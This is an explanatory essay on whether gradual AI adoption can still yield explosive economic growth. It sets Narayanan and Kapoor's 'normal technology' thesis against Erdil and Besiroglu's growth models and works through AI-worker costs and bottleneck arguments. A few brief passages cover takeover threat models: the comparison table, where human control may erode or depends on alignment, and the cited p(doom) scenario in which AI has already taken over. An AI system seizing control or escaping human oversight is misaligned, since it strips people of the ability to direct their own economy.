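# Gradualist views of AI that still predict explosive growth

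## General-purpose technologies, normal technology and explosive growth

Most forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy take one of two views. In the first, AI is a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, which people will absorb over decades and keep under control. In the second, AI systems will take over AI research within a few years, rapidly improve themselves and far surpass human abilities. A small group of researchers, chiefly Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, holds a third view, which can be called "gradualist-transformative". They expect AI to spread through ordinary work over years or decades, and they doubt that automated AI research alone will cause a sudden leap. But they also think the world economy could end up growing about ten times as fast as it does now, with AI doing most of the work.

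A gradualist view of AI contradicts a prediction of explosive growth only if slow change must also be small. Much of the argument over AI assumes that it must, usually based on history. AI is a general-purpose technology, the reasoning goes, and earlier ones took decades to produce large benefits and left people in charge, so AI will do the same.

### Electricity and the long delay

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in 1995. Such a technology finds uses across most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. They called this last feature "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the core technology make research and development more productive in the industries that use it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose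 Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote their example of the electric motor, which saved some energy but mattered far more because it let engineers design better factories.

The definition of a general-purpose technology is loose. Other economists' lists range from the waterwheel to the laser and even include mass production, which led David and Wright to wonder whether history was long enough for so many separate revolutions. Electricity is the standard example, and its record explains why economists expect a delay before such a technology raises productivity.

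David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, asked why total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain) had almost stopped growing while microelectronics, fibre optics and biotechnology were arriving. He found a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. In an earlier version, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In fact, electricity was not yet widespread. The light bulb dated from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to figures from David's work that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats.

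Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. A nineteenth-century factory took its power from water or steam and passed it to the machines through heavy shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they often connected them to sections of the old shafting, so that each motor drove a group of machines. This "group drive" left the factory much as it was. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts were no longer needed. Since the walls didn't have to support shafts, a plant could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and materials moved through it faster. A manager could also alter one department without stopping the rest. But these changes required a new factory, and scrapping an old one that still worked was unprofitable.

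After about 1914, electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plant. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year over the same decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for some three decades. David and Wright found an acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology. They credit the electric motor with only part of the gain. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade, which gave employers new reasons to reorganise.

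Total factor productivity across the private American economy rose by about 22% in the 1920s, or 2% a year. That was a remarkable decade, but economic growth of 30% a year would be far more extreme.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will follow the older pattern. They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and say the word does not understate AI's impact. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

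Their argument follows a technology through three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns the methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of the products into actual use, first as individuals learn to work with them and later as organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a World Bank talk, attaches a speed limit to each stage:

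- **Invention** slows down because researchers herd towards the same ideas.
- **Innovation** has to close the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Products also improve through use, so slow adoption holds back the next version. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.
- **Diffusion** moves at human speed. People need time to learn, firms have to test for safety, and the larger gains wait on new business models, laws and norms. Here Narayanan's own comparison is the electrified factory.

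Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model does not remove them. The thesis depends mainly on this claim. Because of it, Narayanan can say the transformative effects will come "over decades" without forecasting any slowdown in AI research.

The label "normal technology" caused confusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, foresaw "constructive misinterpretation", and within five months Narayanan and Kapoor had published a companion piece to clear some of it up. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that normal means neither mundane nor predictable, and in it they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also write that readers who warmed to the thesis after the disappointing release of GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. The slow timeline never depended on capabilities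 stalling, so it is neither supported by a weak model nor refuted by a breakthrough. They argue that external bottlenecks would keep even self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, though they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified the scope of their slow-diffusion argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they had renamed after their essay, by separating their case about jobs from their case about misuse. Limits on the speed of adoption protect workers from sudden displacement but do little against attackers, who don't need a compliance department's approval, so the argument was never meant to show that AI is safe. The case about misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

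### What counts as explosive growth

Economists have no official threshold for explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count a year as explosive if real gross world product, the inflation-adjusted output of the whole world, exceeds 130% of its maximum in all previous years. Their definition builds on the 30% threshold that Tom Davidson used in a 2021 report on the same question.

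Comparing output with its previous maximum excludes mere recoveries. Suppose a disaster cuts world output from 100 to 60, and the next year it climbs back to 90. That is 50% growth, but the year does not count because 90 is still below 130. Erdil and Besiroglu also define output as what statistical agencies measure, provided they measure it at least as well as they do in today's richest economies, so benefits that never appear in the accounts do not count. A single year above the threshold is enough, even if growth later falls back.

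Growth rates compound, and intuition handles compounding badly. The doubling time of an economy that grows at a steady rate *g* is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, it is about a third larger at 3% growth and nearly fourteen times as large at 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before the end of the century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. They argue that AI able to replace human workers would be an accumulable input, meaning that an economy could increase it by investing part of its output, as it can with machines but not with people.

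### How fast, and how far

The definition does not require growth to jump. If an economy grew by 3% this year and its growth rate rose by one percentage point each year, it would reach 30% in 27 years without a sharp break between one year and the next. Over those 28 years of growth, output would multiply by about 67, compared with little more than doubling at a constant 3%. This path is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that how quickly effects arrive does not determine how large they become.

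*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the normal-technology thesis, makes the same point. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't imply AI is continuous with past technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the pace, denying both that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse and that strict speed limits govern its progress. Gradualists can accept much of the first objection while resisting the second.

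In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, leading to runaway growth in capabilities. In late 2025 its writers joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article setting out what they agree on. Each side describes its own position in the article, so it is a fairly safe basis for comparing both with the middle view.

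| | Normal technology | Gradualist-transformative view | Research-led explosion (*AI 2027*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | Decades, at the speed of people and institutions | Years to decades, sector by sector | Continuous, then very fast once AI automates AI research; probably within a decade |
| **Final growth rate** | Gradual yearly gains, as with electricity or the internet | 30% a year or more | No single figure; a radical transformation of the world |
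| **Main driver** | Adoption: products, learning, new organisations and laws | Broad automation of ordinary work, with AI workers that investment can multiply | AI that improves AI |
| **Human control** | People keep it, and much of their work becomes directing and checking AI | May erode step by step as the economy stops needing people | Hangs on solving alignment (making AI act on human values) before AI becomes superhuman |

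The dates in the middle column are the least certain. *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a web article, reports second-hand from a New York Times interview that Besiroglu and his co-founders thought full automation of labour could take 10 to 30 years. This range is wide enough to overlap with the dates in both neighbouring columns. The *AI 2027* dates are more exact. In the Asterisk statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper.

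Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can hold a position between the two worldviews. They warn in their guide that the worldviews rest on different causal accounts, so mixing them risks inconsistency. The warning is fair against someone who simply averages their predicted dates. But the gradualist-transformative view has its own causal account, in which AI workers accumulate as machines do. This is supposed to explain both the slow start and the enormous growth later.

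Gradualist forecasts of explosive growth also cover an outcome that Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to forecast. In the joint statement, they agree that strong AGI within the next decade would mean their framework had failed. If it arrived more slowly, they think the framework could stay useful along the way, but they don't believe anyone can foresee or plan for the endpoint. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They therefore disagree with the gradualists partly about whether most work will resist automation for that long, and partly about whether it makes sense to forecast what happens if it does not.

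### Who holds the middle view

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their 2023 paper at Epoch AI, a non-profit that Besiroglu had co-founded the year before to study trends in AI. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, supported the project. Barnett also worked at Epoch. Their view is not the institute's, and Erdil has said that many at Epoch expect faster progress than he does.

In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that will build simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs, with the aim of automating all work (*Announcing Mechanize Inc*, 2025). They measure their market by total wages, around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and say complete automation would likely lead to explosive growth. Fortune reported that Besiroglu planned to leave Epoch for Mechanize, that Erdil would also join, and that Barnett had already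 left Epoch. Some people in AI safety took the news badly, including Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and called Besiroglu a traitor.

The view's main proponents now have a financial interest in it, because their company sells tools for automating jobs and does better if investors believe that every job can be automated and that the rewards will be vast. The 2023 paper predates the company, and readers can check its equations themselves. The proponents' later forecasts of how soon full automation will come, and how good it will be for everyone, deserve more suspicion.

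## How AI workers could make growth explosive

Investment can add machines but not people, and with the same number of workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, that growth is therefore "bottlenecked by the growth of human population".

Population limits new ideas too. In semi-endogenous growth models, researchers produce the ideas and each idea is harder to find than the last, so steady progress takes ever more researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that output in such a model can grow only at a small multiple of the population growth rate. They think history fits this reasonably well. Growth sped up over the centuries when better technology kept more people alive, and it stopped speeding up in the mid-twentieth century as population growth slowed. Economists still disagree about how far to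 trust the older data.

AI that could do a worker's whole job would break the link between economic growth and population. Investment in chips would add AI workers, and those workers would produce more output to invest. Electric motors and computers never did this because firms that bought them still needed people to work with them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the record of past technologies is a good guide to most new ones, and they would not expect explosive growth even from cheap fusion power. They make an exception for AI because labour is the most important input to production and the only major one that investment cannot increase.

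### When AI workers also do research

Their main model has two equations. The first describes production:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

*Y* is output and *A* is total factor productivity. *K* is everything that investment can buy, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β means that a 1% increase in *K* raises output by about β%.

The other equation describes research, which raises *A*:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

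*I*<sub>A</sub> is spending on research. A higher λ means extra spending speeds research up more, and a higher φ means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster. If research spending grows by 1% a year, productivity eventually grows by λ/φ% a year.

Now follow a 1% rise in output through the economy, supposing that fixed shares of output go to research and to investment. Both kinds of spending rise by 1%. In time, productivity rises by λ/φ% and the capital stock by 1%, and the extra capital adds another β% to output. So the original 1% comes back as (λ/φ + β)%. If this sum is below 1, each round of growth is smaller than the last and growth dies away unless a rising population props it up. If the sum is above 1, each round is larger. In symbols, growth at a steady rate *g* requires

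$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,g + \beta g$$

and no positive *g* satisfies this unless the sum is exactly 1.

To prove that growth really accelerates above that point, Erdil and Besiroglu split output growth into a part from research and a part from new capital. The research part is proportional to *A*<sup>−φ</sup>*Y*<sup>λ</sup> and the capital part to *A*<sup>1/β</sup>*Y*<sup>1−1/β</sup>. High productivity makes further research harder, but it also makes capital accumulate faster, and low productivity does the reverse. With the right weights, an average of the two parts no longer depends on *A* at all, which leaves a floor under growth:

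$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} \;\ge\; c\,Y^{\,(\lambda/\phi+\beta-1)/(1/\phi+\beta)}$$

Here *c* is a positive constant. When λ/φ + β exceeds 1, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy, taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. With that estimate, β only has to exceed 0.68. A simple reason to think it does is that a second copy of every factory, with its machines and workers, should produce as much as the first, which would make β equal to 1.

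The same arithmetic explains why growth is not already explosive. Erdil told Patel that a 1% increase in capital raises output by about 0.3%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by about 0.6%. While only capital can accumulate, the sum is 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62, well short of 1. Once labour can accumulate too, the sum is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.32 = 1.22.

Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and taken literally it reaches infinity on a particular date. If output doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, which no real economy will achieve. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies a similar equation for AI software, recalls a hyperbolic forecast that wrongly had world population becoming infinite in November 2026. It also reports that the researchers who applied the equation to software treat the infinite value as the point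 where their model breaks down. Erdil and Besiroglu's result is best read in a similar way, as growth that accelerates until it reaches a limit the equations leave out, such as land or energy.

The margin above 1 also depends on how ideas enter production. Bloom and colleagues treat them as a multiplier on everything else. In a more general model, where ideas and machines might have to grow in fixed proportion, Erdil and Besiroglu can guarantee explosive growth only if λ/φ is above 0.5, so a value of 0.32 is too low for that guarantee. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still leaves it to future work to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

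### Growth without any new ideas

Someone who distrusts theories of research can drop it altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu's other model holds technology constant:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

*L* is the number of workers, human or digital, and *K* is now only ordinary capital. People save a share *s* of output. They spend a fraction *f* of their savings on AI workers, which cost *c* dollars each, and the rest on ordinary capital. Doubling both *L* and *K* doubles output, so growth settles at a constant rate rather than accelerating. Whether growth is explosive depends on how high that rate is.

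In the long run *L* and *K* grow in step, which fixes the ratio between them at *f*/((1 − *f*)*c*). Substituting that ratio and ignoring depreciation gives

$$g = s\,A\,c^{-\alpha} f^{\alpha}(1-f)^{1-\alpha}$$

Growth is fastest when *f* equals α. With α at 0.7, roughly labour's share of income, the two terms in *f* multiply to about 0.54. Erdil and Besiroglu get *A* from American data for 2019: output of about $20 trillion, a capital stock of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. That makes *A* about 2,337, and so

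$$g \approx 1262\, s\, c^{-0.7}$$

For growth of at least 30% a year, the cost of an AI worker must satisfy

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times 150{,}000$$

in dollars. To estimate *c*, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, for which they use a best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At the hardware prices they assumed in 2023, that comes to about $15,000. An economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

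The equations imply that at $15,000 per AI worker, each worker, human or digital, would have only about $6,400 of other capital to work with, compared with around $390,000 per American worker in the data. An extra worker would add about $23,000 a year to output, against $78,000 today. So the result holds even if AI workers earn less than current wages, which answers one obvious objection. But it requires them to be fairly productive with almost no equipment, which may be reasonable for bookkeeping but is much less so for mining copper. Nobody has observed an economy with anywhere near so little other capital per worker.

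Another objection is that more workers need not make anyone richer. If the world's population doubled and technology stood still, output might double too, but income per person would stay the same. AI workers, however, don't count as consumers in the national accounts, so the extra output has to become consumption or investment for the same number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that such an increase in output per person is harder without new products, but reply that raising everyone to the standard of living of the richest people would multiply output many times with no new technology. Besiroglu told Patel that average world income is about $10,000 a year, while some people spend millions and still seem to enjoy it.

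### What China's boom lacked

Patel asked whether China's boom, with years of growth above 10%, was in principle the same as growth driven by AI workers. Erdil said the two were similar in some ways, but the most important difference was that China did not multiply its workforce, as AI would. China accumulated a huge amount of capital, adopted new technology and probably educated its people better. Besiroglu rejected the idea that China had therefore shown half of what AI will do, because growth is much faster when capital and labour expand together. On Erdil's figures, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 23%. Doubling both comes close to doubling output, and doubling both again has the same effect, so rapid growth can continue.

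Erdil suggests looking to China in the 2000s to picture very fast growth, though he forecasts even faster growth. Besiroglu prefers the Industrial Revolution as a guide to what people would buy. Britain got rich as people moved on to new products, such as railways and antibiotics, rather than by growing far more of the same crops.

### What an AI worker would cost

The $15,000 figure is worth checking because the saving rate depends on it. Erdil and Besiroglu priced an H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time, at $30,000. They assumed that it does 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, so one chip could run 1.6 brain-sized workers at about $19,000 each. In a footnote, they also add a $30,000 energy bill over three years, which would double the cost. This looks like a large overestimate, because a 700-watt chip uses only about $2,000 of electricity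 in three years at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

The chip's purchase price also leaves out substantial costs. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* puts the cost of setting up, maintaining and operating an H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling. With the other assumptions unchanged, this raises the cost of an AI worker to about $31,000.

| Assumptions | Cost per AI worker | Saving needed for 30% growth |
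|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's example | $15,000 | 20% |
| H100 at $50,000 installed | $31,000 | 33% |
| The same, with all capital losing 30% of its value a year | $31,000 | 67% |
| H100 at $50,000, but the brain does 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second | $312,000 | More than total output |
| H100 at $50,000, after ten years of hardware prices halving every 2.5 years | $2,000 | 5% |

Depreciation matters more than Erdil and Besiroglu allow. They treat it as negligible in their main calculation, although a chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year. They say depreciation of 30% would only double the required saving rate, to 40% in their example, which some East Asian countries have managed. But at the higher chip price, the doubled rate would be 67%, which is very hard to imagine. They also describe the loss from slow investment as minor, although by their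 own equations an average lag of two years between saving and having the capital in use cuts growth from 30% to about 21%.

The slow timeline in the gradualist view, however, supports its prediction of explosive growth. Erdil does not expect AI to do everything that people do remotely until around 2045. If hardware kept getting cheaper at anything like the rate in the last row, the chips to run the first AI able to replace most workers would cost very little by the time it arrived, so an economy that reached full automation later would grow faster once it got there.

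Every row of the table also assumes software that can do an average American worker's job with the same number of operations as the brain. No such software exists yet. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance, as saying that AI was still less cost-efficient than employing people because of hardware and energy costs. He called this a short-term mismatch. Today's prices don't refute the model, since it concerns future software, but they are a reason not to assume that AI companies are bound to match the brain's efficiency soon. They could also surpass it eventually. A company can train a system once and run millions of copies, and it can choose to copy its best system, which an employer can't do with its best employee.

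Besiroglu gave Patel a shorter version of the calculation. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations as a brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months, or six to twelve if the chip cost $50,000. The owner could then buy another, so Besiroglu estimated that the economy would double in around a year. He presents this as a specific, quantitative prediction and wants economists who object that bottlenecks will slow growth to say by how much. If the economy doubled every two years instead, growth would still be 41% a year. If it took five years, growth would be 15%, and the forecast of explosive growth would be wrong.

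Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the sketch ignores the effect of demand on prices. A reader pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that if a chip could do work worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, companies would bid up the price of using one, perhaps tenfold, because supply can't expand quickly. Companies renting chips would then take longer to recoup their spending. Chip factories would also become enormously profitable, so the longer-run limit on growth is what it takes to build more of them rather than the rental price.

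They also left out robot bodies. Their paper mentions industrial robots at around $100,000 each, several times the cost of the chips, though mass production might bring this down. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is much more pessimistic. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often the hardest for machines. The paper assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work. With the world's AI computing capacity growing by about 22% a year, machines can take over the physical work only after 92 years.

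That would postpone explosive growth beyond this century, but the inputs are extreme. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that a human brain does about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, which covers both thinking and moving. The robots in the paper need about 280 times as many. The delay also depends heavily on how fast computing capacity grows. If capacity doubled every year, the delay would shrink from 92 years to 27. Even so, the price of an AI worker at a desk may be a poor guide to the price of one on a building site.

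### A temporary surge

Growth could also pass 30% for a while even if its long-run rate never changed. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the tasks in the economy and does them so cheaply that they are no longer a constraint, while people still do the other 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and when σ is below 1 the scarcest task holds back output. If people still do a fraction *f* of tasks, total output rises by a factor of

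$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

With *f* at 0.1 and σ at 0.5, the factor is 100. One factor of ten comes from workers moving from the automated tasks to the remaining tenth, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much labour. The other comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting output. For comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review's range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States.

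Whether a hundredfold increase counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. Spread evenly over about 17 years or less, it means growth above 30% a year. Over 50 years, it would mean a little under 10%. This is a problem for anyone who expects slow adoption, because gradual diffusion could spread the increase over so many years that growth never passes the 30% threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate this argument below their other two. The formula treats the supply of AI labour on automated tasks as practically unlimited, but they estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million brain-sized workers. They also admit they have no good evidence for the size of *f*. The argument is mainly useful as a fallback, since it implies that growth could still be extraordinary for a decade or two even if people remained essential to a tenth of the economy.

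### What other growth models find

Researchers outside Epoch describe the same central mechanism. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that machines able to replace workers throughout production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. In their simplest case, each machine can build *A* machines a year, which leads directly to compound growth. Automating research would also speed up growth, but might not be enough by itself to raise it dramatically.

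They also show that explosive growth does not require a sudden breakthrough in AI. As long as someone can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make the machines worth buying, even if they never get cheaper. *GATE* (2025) follows a similar logic, simulating automation that gradually turns labour into an input that can be accumulated.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds data to the loop. Data lets machines take on more tasks, and capital supplies the machines. Accumulating either alone gives finite growth, but accumulating both makes output unbounded in finite time. The result holds even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at any given level of automation, because the set of automated tasks keeps expanding. This fits Erdil's view that AI will spread widely rather than stay in a few laboratories, because companies need to use it across the economy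 to collect the data that will improve it.

The models disagree much more about how fast "dramatic" growth is. Rafael Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives a formula that makes the dispute easy to see. If machines do everything and no other input is scarce, then

$$g = s\,q - \delta$$

where *q* is the yearly output from each dollar of machine capital and δ is depreciation. He takes his central growth rate of 18% from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who set *q* at 0.5 and depreciation at 10%. Even 18% requires households in their model to invest 56% of output. To get to 30% they would have to invest 80%.

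Erdil and Besiroglu's example implies a *q* of about 1.5, three times as high, though using the more expensive H100 lowers it to 0.9. In the American data they use, a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year. The two calculations differ mainly over how much equipment an automated economy needs to produce a dollar of output, and Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of that for an economy of robots, data centres, mines and power systems. I would not read much into whether a model predicts growth just above or just below 30%, because even at 18% a year output doubles about every four years, far faster than in any large economy so far.

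*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) derives a growth rate of 20 to 30% a year from the historical improvement of computing, and tests rates from 5 to 40%. In its scenario, AI has already taken over, so the saving rate that drives growth is the AI's.

Who does the saving matters in less drastic cases too. If income moves from workers to the owners of capital, total saving could rise, because people who live off capital tend to save more. But if retired people own most of the capital, total saving could fall. Trammell and Korinek find that when machine productivity keeps improving, saving is unlikely to fall fast enough to stop growth accelerating. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) focuses on saving and examines when the income from machines is enough to pay for the next round of automation.

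Forecasts for the next few years are far lower, but they mostly concern a period when AI does only part of the work and people remain the scarce input. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9% a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the bottom of that range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point by 2030. This is consistent with the review that predicts a dramatic acceleration, which also lists Korinek as an author, because the two concern different situations.

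### How likely the authors think it is

Predictions of this kind are older than today's AI. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy that grows at 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads. Afterwards it grows at about the rate at which computing improves, which he put at around 40% a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson's 2021 report tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Trammell and Korinek decline to give any odds.

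Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is higher, though they state it in two ways. In their introduction, they give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. In their conclusion, they assume near-complete automation and call explosive growth "about as likely as not", which means 33 to 66% on their scale. If the first estimate is right, the probability of explosive growth given automation must be at least 50%, and higher if automation is uncertain. The conclusion is the better guide, since they say they do not argue in the paper that automation will arrive this century. They consider it unreasonable to put the probability of explosive growth below 20% given AI that can do most or all tasks.

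They reached these odds by judgement, not calculation. They considered that the objections are likely to be right or wrong together. If vast numbers of AI workers prove very good at solving problems, they may find ways around several obstacles at once. If extra intelligence is worth less than the models imply, automation will be less profitable, investment will be slower and governments will find it easier to refuse it. Most of the remaining doubt concerns regulation, scarce physical inputs and work that stays with people.

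## Whether bottlenecks would keep growth low

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth usually accept that it could become extremely good at many tasks, but they argue that the tasks it can't do would hold growth back. When tasks complement one another, doing more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Inference Magazine gives the example of a packaging machine for cotton goods that already runs at its limit. Automating the weaving would save labour, but the output of finished goods could not rise.

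In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower-improving ones, including many services, grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, machines can take over nearly every task while growth stays limited, because the few remaining tasks hold back the rest. Growth can explode if machines take over all of production and research, and under certain conditions automating research alone could be enough.

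Charles Jones has since developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they point out that a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Computing power became so cheap that it did not become a larger part of the economy, even though its quantity grew enormously. They suggest that AI could follow the same course.

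### Automating nine tasks in ten

How much a bottleneck limits output depends partly on whether workers can move to it. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over ten equally important tasks, and more of one task cannot make up for less of another. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does as much of each as anyone could want. If the workers stay where they are, output does not rise, because the tenth task still has only ten people. If all 100 move to the tenth task, they can do ten times as much of it, and output rises tenfold.

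Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI takes over (in the earlier formula for a temporary surge, *f* was the share left to people). With all workers moving to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, this is 1/(1 − *f*), or tenfold at *f* = 0.9. When σ is 0.5, it is 1/(1 − *f*)², or a hundredfold.

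The example ignores limits on capital. It assumes that AI labour is free and unlimited, and that workers who move to new tasks need no extra buildings or equipment and are as good at those tasks as the people already doing them. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI only ever supplied nine times as much labour on each task as people do now, even full automation would raise output at most about tenfold.

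As with the temporary surge described earlier, whether a tenfold rise meets the 30% threshold depends on its pace. Over 10 years, it amounts to about 26% a year, and ordinary growth of 3% on top would bring that to almost exactly 30%. Over 40 years, it is only about 6% a year.

These averages assume that output grows evenly, but it may not. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, if AI takes over a constant number of tasks each year, most of the growth comes late, because automating a task relieves the bottleneck more when fewer tasks remain. If AI takes over 90% of tasks at a steady pace over 40 years, with σ at 0.5, output grows by about 5% in the first year and by 50% in the last. Growth exceeds 30% only in the final three years, but one such year is enough to meet their definition of explosive growth.

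The table gives the longest that automating 90% of tasks can take while still producing at least one year of 30% growth.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total rise in output | If output grows evenly | If AI takes over tasks at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 8.8 years | 30 years |
| 0.3 | 27-fold | 12.5 years | 45 years |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 17.5 years | 64 years |

Slow diffusion is therefore compatible with explosive growth if adoption does not slow down toward the end. But the hardest tasks and the most reluctant employers probably come last. If AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, rather than the same number, output grows steadily and the much shorter limits apply.

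Growth after that depends on the last tenth of the work. If people always have to do it, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at it. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, which would double output in about 139 years. If AI takes over the last tenth too, the economy no longer needs human labour and can grow as fast as it can build machines. Ten more years of 30% growth would turn a tenfold rise in output into a nearly 140-fold rise. Explosive growth could therefore follow a transition that was too slow to count as explosive, so slow diffusion alone would only delay it.

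### The numbers behind the objection

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections to explosive growth are not quantitative. They think a critic who wants to show that bottlenecks would keep growth low has to give the share of tasks that will stay with people and how hard it is to substitute other tasks for them. In their deliberately pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is a third, but output still rises eightfold. They say this growth would be explosive if it happened in less than a decade, although by their definition it would have to happen in under eight years.

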